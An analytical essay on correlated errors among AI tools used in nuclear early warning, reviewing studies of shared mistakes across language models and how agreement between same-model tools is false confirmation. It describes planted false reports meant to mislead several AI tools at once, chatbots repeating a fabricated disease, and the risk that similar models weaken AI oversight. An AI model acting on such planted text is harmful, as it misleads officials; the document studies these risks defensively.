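Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and get 61.9 each. They would have got 62.1 each if both had kept their evaluators.

The loss comes from the firm that hires second. When both firms use the algorithm, the first hires someone worth 73.9 on average, up from 71.4 with an evaluator. But the second has to take the algorithm's second choice, who is worth 50 on average. Its own evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates independently, and the firm would have hired someone worth 52.7 on average.

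Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, for any level of evaluator accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that produces this result. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about first place, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The second is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Some kinds of error do not meet these conditions, and sharing then does no harm or even helps.

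The effect is usually small. In the example above, each firm loses about 0.2%, and the loss disappears if the algorithm's factor rises from 2.2 to 2.23. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's own case with three firms and four candidates, utility per firm is .551 with the algorithm and .552 without it, though the loss in another of their examples is about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that in a more general version, firms choosing selfishly still get at least half of the best achievable total. But the proof assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If sources violate this assumption badly enough, the loss has no limit. Planted text is meant to cause this violation by making a false explanation look better than the true one.

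Much of the hiring model does not apply to warning. Firms compete for candidates, so one firm's hire leaves fewer for the others, but two warning offices can both accept the same conclusion. The firms also know how accurate each ranking is, whereas nobody knows how accurately any tool detects preparations for nuclear war. The incentive does apply, because each office judges a tool by its own results, and those results do not include how much the other offices benefit from its independence.

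When decisions depend on agreement, that incentive can do far more damage than it does in hiring. Suppose analysts in two offices each wrongly report attack preparations on 4% of the occasions when there are none. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.16% of those occasions. A shared AI tool with a 2% error rate would halve each office's errors, so each office would be right to prefer it if it considered only its own record. But both offices would then be wrong on 2% of those occasions, more than twelve times as often.

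This comparison favours the analysts by treating their errors as independent. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the case against monoculture often relies on implausibly independent alternatives, since people also share a culture, biases and information. Raghavan himself co-wrote the original hiring model. If the analysts already shared a quarter of their errors, both would be wrong on about 1.1% of occasions, and the shared tool would nearly double that rate. If they shared half, the tool would not make joint errors more frequent. Whether a common model weakens confirmation therefore depends on how independent the human judgements it replaced were, and there is no public measurement of that for warning staff.

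Hedden and Raghavan also point out that one tool can combine many separate judgements. In their simulations, firms that shared an average of everyone's estimates hired better people than firms that each relied on their own. Warning offices that pooled their estimates in the same way would probably get a better answer too. But because the offices would be sharing one answer, their agreement would not confirm it.

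### A fabricated report reaches three tools

Suppose that during a tense week, someone publishes a convincing but false report that a rival state has moved warheads from storage to a missile base. Three tools built on the same model process it. A monitor that scans public websites flags the report as credible. An intelligence summariser receives both the report and the monitor's alert, and writes that two sources indicate a movement of warheads. A planning assistant works from the summary and recommends putting some forces on higher alert. A senior official sees three products, each from a different office, that appear to agree.

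The arithmetic for two alarms applies here too. If the model accepts 90% of true reports of this kind and 30% of false ones, the monitor's acceptance triples the odds that the report is true. An official who had put the chance at 10% should raise it to 25%. Once the monitor has accepted the report, a second tool with the same weights and the same input text will almost certainly accept it too, whether or not it is true, so its agreement adds almost no evidence. If the official treated the three products as independent judgements, they would triple the odds three times and put the chance at 75%.

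The summariser's two sources are also one source, because the monitor's alert came from the report. This is circular confirmation, in which a claim returns to its readers by another route and appears to support itself. It could happen again if a journalist wrote about the alert and the monitor picked up the article. The planning assistant adds no evidence, because its task was to plan a response on the assumption that the warheads had moved. It would have produced the same plan even if the report had been true.

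Something similar has happened in medicine. In 2024, researchers in Gothenburg invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing one's eyes. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they published two blog posts and two research reports about it under a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the chatbots that repeated the claim. Futurism reports that this began within weeks, and that peer-reviewed papers later cited the fake ones. A doctor who asked two chatbots and then searched the literature could have found three sources that agreed, all based on the same few pages. Nobody had published anything to contradict the claim because nobody else had heard of the disease. People with access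 to satellite pictures would be more likely to challenge a claim about a missile base.

Intelligence agencies have made this kind of mistake without AI. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council in 2003 that Iraq had biological weapons and the means to make them. According to the National Security Archive, that claim relied mainly on information the CIA had obtained indirectly from a single informant, code-named Curveball.

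Using a different model for the summariser might catch a clumsy forgery that the first model missed. But if the text contains no sign of being false, any number of unrelated models could read it carefully and accept it. Their agreement would be evidence that the report is convincing, but it wouldn't establish that the warheads moved.

New evidence has to come from something that the report did not cause. A satellite picture of the base would qualify, and so would an intercepted message sent before the report appeared. The official should still have the picture interpreted without reference to the report, since a model that has just been given a report about warheads may be more likely to identify them in a blurred image of lorries. Fresh observations can also be circular. If the official raises the alert level and the rival then disperses its missiles, satellites will correctly record the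 dispersal, but it may be a response to the alert, so it would not show that the original report was true.

Disagreement between the tools would be more informative than agreement. If the summariser rejected a report that the monitor had accepted, even though both used the same weights and read the same text, the official would learn that the model's verdict depended on chance or small differences in wording, and that the monitor's alert deserved less trust than it first seemed to.

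## How often today's language models fail together

An official who sees two tools agree needs to know how often such tools are wrong together. Nobody has published that figure for warning tools. Researchers have measured it for language models on exams, forecasts and judgements about text. However, they use at least three measures, and a high score on one does not imply a high score on another.

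### Three measures of shared error

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Each gets 20 wrong, including 10 that both get wrong. They give the same wrong answer on 6 of those 10.

When both models are wrong, they agree 6 times out of 10, or 60%. This rate shows whether they make the same mistakes, but not how often.

Pairwise error correlation measures how far two models tend to be wrong on the same cases, even if their wrong answers differ. If two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about 4. If they are instead both wrong on 10, the overlap is 6 above that level. The largest possible overlap, 20, would be 16 above it, so the correlation is 6/16, or about 0.38.

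The all-wrong rate is the share of cases that every model in the group gets wrong, which is 10% for this pair. For three or more models, nobody can calculate it from the results for each pair alone. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this with an example equivalent to the following table, in which three models face four equally common kinds of event.

| Kind of event | Who is wrong in the first group | Who is wrong in the second group |
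|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model is wrong half the time and any two models are wrong together a quarter of the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero, as it would be if their errors were independent. But the models in the first group are never all wrong at once, while those in the second are all wrong a quarter of the time. An official could not tell the two groups apart from pairwise statistics alone.

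The all-wrong rate is enough for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a missile is in flight, because tools that are wrong must all give the same wrong answer. On an open question, such as why a rival is moving fuel trucks, tools can be wrong in different ways, and an analyst who sees conflicting explanations will know that something is wrong. The dangerous case is when all the tools give the same wrong explanation, so the measure for open questions should be how often that happens.

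### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 exam questions with four options. The other leaderboard, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options.

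When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues call this measure pairwise error correlation, but it is the first of the three measures above, and it doesn't show how often both models are wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports, from the same research, that two models gave the same wrong answer on 9.2% of all Helm questions and 17.7% of all Hugging Face questions.

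Shared origins made a modest difference. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on Helm. A shared base architecture, which only the Hugging Face data recorded, added about 8 points. But a typical pair on Hugging Face from different companies and with different base architectures still agreed about 40% of the time, three times the chance rate.

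Some models were close to duplicates. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A buyer who chose them as independent checks on each other would have had almost no protection.

The third dataset is a little closer to an analyst's work than an exam is, because CV ratings, like intelligence assessments, usually have no answer key. Twenty models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the combinations. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' departures from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation could come from the human ratings, because if the researchers were unusually harsh on one CV, all twenty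 models would seem to overrate it.

### Problems that defeat every model

Chen collected answers from 67 models by 21 developers in June 2026. The models ranged from the leading public ones of the time to ones small enough to run on a laptop. The main test used competition mathematics problems with a single correct answer. All 67 models answered 330 of these problems, 17 of which no model got right.

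The all-wrong rate was therefore 5.2%. To test whether pairwise statistics would have predicted this rate, Chen measured how often each pair of models failed together. Chen then fitted a standard statistical model (a Gaussian copula) to all the pairs and simulated how often all the models would fail together. The simulation gave 2.3%, or between seven and eight problems instead of 17.

The likely reason is that some problems defeat everyone at once. Suppose a fraction s of problems defeats every model, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability a. For m models, the all-wrong rate is:

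s + (1 − s)aᵐ

If s is 5% and a is 20%, two models are both wrong on 8.8% of problems, and five models are all wrong on just over 5%. Even a thousand models would all be wrong on 5%. The pairwise model has no such minimum, so its predicted rate falls towards zero as the group grows. The term s plays the same role as the shared-cause term in the beta-factor model used by reactor engineers.

This gap matters less for a warning centre with only two or three tools. Pairwise statistics describe a pair exactly, and in Chen's data the shortfall grew gradually as models were added, reaching a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. But a small group has fewer members that might get the answer right.

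| Task | Models | Questions | All wrong | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | Up to 3% |
| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 6.2–22.0% |

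The counts of all-wrong problems are small. In the main test, the excess over the prediction is nine or ten problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key or the automatic marking would shrink it a lot, since a faulty key makes every model look wrong at once. For the programming problems, Chen guarded against this by keeping only those whose published solution passed the tests. The simpler of the two pairwise predictions was too low there by a factor of about three, but this is based on only five problems. The size of the gap also depends on the statistical method. An earlier version of the analysis, which used a cruder kind of correlation, put it at a factor of 32.

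On the science questions, how often every model failed depended on the form of the question. At least one of 52 models answered each multiple-choice question correctly. Chen then removed the options from the same set of questions and had 18 models write their own answers. All 18 were wrong on the same 10 of the 79 questions with complete results (13%). If 52 models guessed at random among four options, they would almost never all be wrong, so a multiple-choice exam can hide a gap in knowledge that every model shares. The smaller group may explain part of the change, because 18 models have fewer chances than 52 to produce a right answer. Five language models marked the written answers by majority vote. Counting an answer as correct only if all five accepted it raised the all-wrong rate from 13% to 24%, and counting it if any one did lowered the rate to 4%.

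Intelligence questions are rarely multiple choice, so the free-response figures are more relevant. But an all-wrong rate counts the questions every model got wrong, whether or not their answers matched. If eighteen models each gave a different wrong answer, they would confuse an analyst but not give false confirmation.

### Forecasts

Strategic warning is a kind of forecasting. Spiro took 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all resolved between 2019 and 2025, and asked three models for the probability of each event. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old.

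The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Some answers had probably leaked into the training data, but leaving out the quarter or so of questions where this seemed likely barely changed the figure. For three models, the formula for the effective number of sources gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 (Spiro puts it at 1.3), so on this measure the second and third models added very little.

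The correlation is hard to interpret because it counts bad luck as shared error. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so both models' errors contain the same outcome. If events each have a 20% chance of happening, and two forecasters toss separate coins to decide whether to say 0% or 40%, their misjudgements are unrelated, but their errors by this definition have a correlation of 0.8.

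The human crowd on Metaculus had a mean squared error of 0.084 on the same questions. That includes the error from luck that even a perfect forecaster would have, so luck can account for at most 0.084 of the models' error variance, which was about 0.16. Subtracting this maximum gives a rough correction for luck. It leaves a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the models' own misjudgements, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.5 independent sources. The true figure is probably between 1.2 and 1.5.

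Language models also make correlated errors when they estimate numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. Different models tended to err in the same direction on the same problem. The errors in their single estimates had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates provided about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, too few to explain the result.

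The direction of the errors matters more for warning than their size. All three of Spiro's models overestimated how likely events were, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. The average overestimate on geopolitical questions was 7 points. Warning tools with the same bias would be more likely to produce shared false alarms than shared misses.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' bias. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would have said. But they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models' answers was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is weak reassurance, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the Metaculus crowd, which is unusually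 skilled and was more accurate than any of the three models, had little reason to defer to them.

A further comparison suggests that people's biases shaped the models' forecasts, rather than the reverse. Before ChatGPT was released, the crowd already overestimated the same kinds of event as the models. On geopolitical questions its forecasts were 7 points too high, like the models'. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the comparison covers only five subject categories, but it would make sense if the models had learned their biases from human writing. In that case, an analyst who checks a model's forecast against their own judgement may miss an error because they share the model's bias.

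### Shared flaws or hard questions

Students who have never met will still tend to miss the same exam questions if some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 5% error rate, and half are hard, with a 55% error rate. Each student gets 30% wrong overall. If only question difficulty links their errors, two students will both be wrong on about 15% of questions. Multiplying their overall error rates, as if their errors were unrelated, would give 9%.

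*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) objects that researchers who claim models agree too much have to choose a baseline for how much agreement would be normal. Garg had earlier co-written the leaderboard study whose findings this paper qualifies.

They reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, then measured how much agreement remained. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

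In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, and the excess agreement vanished. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. The method calls a question hard if most of the models get it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, it classes the affected questions as very hard and doesn't detect the blind spot. Jo and colleagues therefore can't say whether the Helm models are nearly independent or so alike that the data can't reveal it. They conclude that some monoculture is real among the models on Hugging Face, which has a wider range of contributors, because models with a common origin form clusters that neither overall accuracy nor subject specialisation explains.

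The objection most weakens the comparison of 60% with 33%, which assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. If 80% of those who miss a question fall for one trick option and the rest split evenly between the other two, two unconnected models will agree 66% of the time when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that wrong answers are not all alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a fairer baseline, which estimates how tempting each wrong option is from how often other models chose it. The objection does less to weaken the effect of a shared company or architecture, which is measured by comparing pairs of models on the same questions, so difficulty should affect both sides of the comparison.

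All 67 models got the same 17 mathematics problems wrong. Counting these failures requires no baseline, but explaining them does, because the models might share some flaw or these might be the 17 hardest problems. Shared forecasting errors have the same two possible explanations, since an event that nobody could have foreseen is the extreme case of a hard question.

Separating the two explanations requires a measure of difficulty that does not come from the models' own mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the amount of human disagreement. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Earlier researchers had put each pair to 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct.

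The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among sentence pairs that people found similarly difficult. The correlation fell to 0.06, whereas it would have stayed roughly the same if difficulty had been the only link between the models. Difficulty for people does not capture everything that makes a sentence hard for a model, but a sentence pair that is easy for people and hard for every model is the kind of shared blind spot at issue.

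All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On 29 of the 51, they gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, compared with 63% when the models disagreed. But that still means about one in eleven unanimous verdicts was wrong, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong in only about one in 5,000.

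People's judgements were also correlated. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent ones, depending on the set of sentences. This supports the argument that critics of AI monoculture compare it with an idealised alternative, though by this measure people still did about twice as well as the models.

If two tools are both wrong on the same 15% of cases, an official has the same reason to doubt a second alarm whether the tools share a flaw or the cases are hard. The cause does affect the remedy. A different model might correct a flaw in training, but if a satellite picture is too blurred for anyone to read, the official needs a better picture.

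### Shared errors without an answer key

All these measurements require knowing the right answers, which a warning centre will not have during a crisis. Gorbett and colleagues asked how much shared error anyone can prove without those answers.

Their method uses pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, and a person can check this without knowing any arithmetic. The rate at which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for the two models' rate of shared error, and the researchers call it the consistency floor.

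The floor misses errors that are consistent. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 both also accept the true one. The check detects 6 shared errors. In at least some of the other 4, both models may have accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which an observer who doesn't know which claim is true can't distinguish from two models agreeing on the truth.

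The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on four sets of such pairs. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false on the three sets that involved reading short passages or judging film reviews. The certified floor was only 2% to 11%. On the fourth set, made up of simple factual statements, less than 3% was false. The researchers also proved that without known answers, nobody can rule out that everything two models jointly accept is false, so the method can detect shared errors but can't show that two tools have none.

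A warning centre could easily run the check by asking each tool separately whether a convoy is carrying warheads and whether it is carrying none, and distrusting both tools if they answered yes to both questions. The centre would need to choose pairs of claims that cannot both be true. "The rival is holding an exercise" and "the rival is preparing an attack" would be unsuitable, because an exercise can be cover for an attack. The check also gets weaker as tools get more consistent, because it detects only contradictions. Two tools that shared a coherent but false story about an exercise would pass.

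Gorbett and colleagues also trained programs to spot shared errors from the models' internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the better version scored 0.82 when trained on labelled examples of the same task, but only about 0.65 on tasks it had not seen. Hardly any labelled examples of nuclear crises exist to train on.

### From test questions to warning data

The test results make it very hard to defend the assumption that models from different companies make independent errors, but the results do not provide a number that a warning centre could use.

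In the earlier example, two sources each give a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 occasions. If they shared 39% of their false alarms, in line with Kohli's correlation, both would give a false alarm on the same occasion about once in 2,600. A second alarm would then make the evidence of an attack only about twice as strong, instead of 900 times as strong.

But Kohli's models were wrong about a third of the time, and nobody knows whether the same correlation would hold for errors that happen once in a thousand times. It might be lower if rare errors are mostly specific to one model, or higher because a well-tested tool will fail mainly on events unlike anything in its training, which are likely to be unfamiliar to other tools too.

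Warning material differs from exam questions in other ways, some of which would make joint errors less likely. The tests gave every model identical information, whereas an agency in Washington and a command staff in Nebraska may hold different files. The tests also required an answer, one word in Kohli and one number in Spiro, while a warning tool could report that the evidence was too thin to judge. Contractors would adapt their models with classified examples, which might correct some shared errors. But deception could make joint errors more likely, because a rival's planners would try to make the evidence hard to read, whereas exam writers generally try to make their questions clear.

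Of these studies, the sentence-judging test comes closest to testing how models handle ambiguous evidence. When all nine models failed, about half of their mistakes were seeing a contradiction where most people did not, although contradictions made up only 17% of the correct answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain the shared errors, because even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

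A government could replay its own records through several tools and count how often they were wrong together. The records would have to cover events that were not in the models' training data, which rules out the famous false alarms. The government would also need a great many records. The United States held about 3,700 routine conferences on possible threats in 1979 and the first half of 1980. If two tools went through all of them without a joint false alarm, the government could be 95% confident only that the joint rate was below about 1 in 1,200.

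## Whether more capable models make shared failure less likely

Two tools cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. If developers produce models that err on 1 case in 1,000, two tools built on them will err together on at most 1 case in 1,000, however similar they are. An optimist can therefore argue that ordinary progress will make shared failures rarer, even if nobody tries to make models more different.

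Some results fit the view that more capable models are less likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou tested 38 recent models on ten sets of questions. They left a set of school mathematics problems out of their analysis of five-model groups because too few groups failed together on it. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 models answered three sets of questions about sentences. All 32 departed from the human answer on 38 questions in the set where their average accuracy was 66%, compared with 8 questions in the set where it was 81% and 4 in the set where it was 91%. But the sets pose different tasks, so accuracy was not the only difference between them.

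The pessimistic view is that as models improve, they first lose the errors peculiar to one model and keep the ones that all strong models make. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert services, formalizes this view by splitting a model's error rate into a common part and an individual part and assuming that the common share grows with capability. If so, the rate at which models err together could fall or rise, depending on whether errors become rarer faster than they become shared.

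### Fewer errors against more sharing

Two tools can each become more accurate and still fail together more often. Suppose two older tools are each wrong on 10% of cases, independently, so both are wrong on 1%. If their replacements are each wrong on only 2% of cases but have three-fifths of those errors in common, both are wrong on 1.2%.

The second tool has also become a poorer check on the first. In the older pair, it was right on 90% of the cases the first got wrong, but in the newer pair it is right on only about 40%. An official who assumed the new tools' errors were independent would expect both to fail together on 0.04% of cases, a thirtieth of the true rate.

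The table shows how much of their error the new tools can share before the new pair does worse than the old pair. The old tools are wrong on 10% of cases in every column.

| Error rate of each new tool | Old tools shared no errors | Old tools shared 10% | Old tools shared 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 34% | 52% |
| 3% | 32% | 60% | 88% |
| 2% | 49% | 90% | Any amount |
| 1% | Any amount | Any amount | Any amount |

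In most of this range, the benefit of greater capability outweighs the harm from more correlated errors. The example in which better tools make a worse pair also depends on the old tools having almost no errors in common. If they had shared even 3% of their errors, the new pair would have been better. Language models from different developers already share far more than that, so replacing one generation with the next will probably reduce joint errors. The danger is greater when similar AI tools replace sources that were close to independent, such as an intelligence analyst and a radar crew.

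### Similarity and capability

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether more capable models make more similar mistakes. They first had to remove the agreement that comes from being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is:

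CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find the observed agreement on one question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and add up the results for all the options. They then average over all questions. For questions with k options, the chance agreement is:

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option if wrong answers are spread evenly across the incorrect options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

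If two models each give a single answer per question and are right on 80% of four-option questions, they would agree by chance on about 65% of them (0.64 + 0.04/3). If they agree on 75%, their CAPA is about 0.28. On yes-or-no questions, CAPA for two such equally accurate models equals the correlation between their errors.

Goel and colleagues used the answers that 130 models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard gave to 11,828 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and to 23 sets of reasoning tasks from another benchmark. They sorted the models by accuracy into five groups and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. This kept distillation and retraining within one company from inflating the result.

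Average similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks, including in all 14 subjects of the exam and most of the reasoning tasks. Using a simpler measure, Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers.

Training models to follow instructions seems to contribute, since the similarity of models' errors rose more steeply with capability among those that had gone through this stage. In a small side test, a Falcon model had CAPA scores of 0.04 and 0.02 with similar-sized models from Meta and Mistral before instruction training, and the scores between the instruction-trained versions were 0.17 and 0.16. Goel and colleagues suspect that developers use similar examples at this stage.

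Guessing may explain some of the trend. Most of the exam questions have up to ten options, and the weakest models must have guessed at many of them. Random guesses are independent, so similarity would rise as models stopped guessing, even if strong models were no more alike than average ones. Goel and colleagues checked whether hard questions explained the trend and found that similarity increased only slightly on the hardest, though they judged difficulty by how many models failed.

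CAPA also has a limitation that matters for warning. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) points out that pooled agreement scores mix the errors models make in different true states of the world. Two warning tools could share most of their missed attacks and few of their false alarms, but a pooled score from peacetime records would reflect almost only the false alarms.

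### Models of 2026

No one appears to have published a rerun of the five-group comparison on this year's models. Tieman and Markou calculated CAPA for the models they tested, but they held capability fixed, so they didn't study its effect. They found that CAPA is too high because two models picked the same wrong option at up to 3.2 times the rate built into CAPA. When they used their own baseline, which accounts for some wrong options being more tempting, agreement on wrong answers was 0.09 for the least similar fifth of model pairs and 0.17 for the most similar fifth, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

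Results from Chen allow a rough test of the pessimist's reply. On a mix of older, largely solved benchmarks, the best of 15 models missed 7.7% of questions, and 3.3% were missed by all 15. The other 14 models therefore all missed 43% of the questions that the best model missed. On harder questions from MMLU-Pro, the best model missed 15% and 3% were missed by all 15, so the equivalent figure was only 20%. The best model's mistakes were more widely shared where it made fewer of them, as the pessimist would expect. But only 16 questions on the older benchmarks and 6 from MMLU-Pro were missed by all 15 models, and mistakes in the older benchmarks' answer keys could produce the same pattern.

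In programming, by contrast, one study found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had twelve mostly small or older models write programs for 224 problems, then compared which tests each program failed. On a scale where 0 means independence, one pair that included the strongest model scored 0.80, while a pair of weak models scored 2.40.

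Part of this gap arises simply because a program that fails one test cannot share many failures with one that fails eight. Goel and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models of similar accuracy. Even in the programming experiment, failures were far from independent. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. A nuclear crisis would be an edge case for any warning tool, and the programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, although the larger number of edge-case tests accounts for some of the increase.

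### Wrong answer keys

If 5% of the answer key were wrong, two flawless models would appear to make the same mistakes on those questions. Because they would agree on every question, their CAPA would be 1, the highest possible score for shared error, although neither had made an error.

The distortion from faulty answer keys grows as models improve. Suppose 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, the models' real errors are independent, and no model gives any of the key's wrong answers. If two models are each really wrong on 10% of questions, about 31% of either model's apparent errors will be shared by the other. If they are each really wrong on 1%, the figure will be about 76%. Faulty keys alone could therefore produce the trend that worries pessimists, in which more capable models share a larger proportion of their errors.

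Such faults are common in difficult benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 250 questions from four benchmarks on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The physicists blamed a defective question or answer key in 143 cases, the marking in 95, and the model in only 12. In one case, the marking program rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key expressed the same quantity as √6P/18.

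Faulty answer keys should be most common among questions that a strong model fails every time, so these proportions do not apply to all its errors. After the physicists removed the flawed questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, the model still got about 21% of its attempts wrong. The audit also examined only one model's failures, so it does not establish how many joint failures are false.

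Using several benchmarks does not fully protect against wrong labels, because developers of new benchmarks copy labels from old ones, errors included, as Land (2026) found in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Land used patterns in models' results to flag suspect questions, and 81% of those flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Wrong labels can also cause real shared errors if developers train their models on them. One model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, while comparable models agreed with 38%, which could mean that it had learned them.

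The objection is much weaker against Goel and colleagues' result. In a related experiment on questions from the same exam, one of the larger models, with 70 billion parameters, was right only 51% of the time, so a few per cent of wrong answers in the key could explain little of its error. Faulty keys also explained little of the shared error on Fermi problems in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*.

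The evidence is therefore weakest at the very low error rates that warning tools would need. Goel and colleagues measured models that were often wrong, and faulty answer keys matter little for such models. When errors are rare, a few bad labels could account for most of the errors that models appear to share. A government that tested tools on its own records would have the same difficulty, because analysts may still disagree about whether a past mobilisation was a bluff.

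### Errors that people would catch

People may also misjudge some of the cases that more capable models still get wrong. Replacing a human analyst with a second AI tool would then lose little protection, since the analyst would probably have made the same mistake. If people find the remaining cases easy, a human check becomes more valuable as models improve, because it catches errors that a second model would repeat.

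Errors seem to persist in more capable models. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from benchmarks that leading models had nearly solved. On most of these benchmarks, the faulty questions had caused most of the apparent errors, but almost every model still made mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark, including those that tested simple tasks. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

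Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol still usually missed after the corrections. In one, all four attempts found the three numbers needed but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. A person with little knowledge of physics could catch this by rereading the question. In another, about an exploding projectile, every attempt used a sound rule about the centre of mass even though the fragments could land at different times. A similar error in a warning tool, such as applying a sound rule about missile movements to the wrong kind of military exercise, would be harder to catch because each step would look correct.

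### Rarer errors and skipped checks

Better tools could also change how people behave. If an officer calls a radar station to check every alarm and the tools turn out to be right for years, the officer may start to see the call as pointless. Goel and colleagues suggest that people might defer more to AI as its mistakes become harder to find, but they did not test this.

NORAD set up a separate test site, and Strategic Air Command adopted a rule about checking sensor data, only after the visible errors of 1979 and 1980 prompted them to. A long period without errors could plausibly weaken such precautions, but these episodes support that idea only indirectly and do not show that it would happen.

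Officers could cancel the benefit of better tools by skipping a fairly small share of checks. Suppose new tools cut the joint error rate from 1% to 0.2%, and a separate check, when done, catches 95% of joint errors. With the old tools and a check every time, joint errors would get through in 0.05% of cases. With the new tools, the rate would be the same if officers skipped the check about one time in five.

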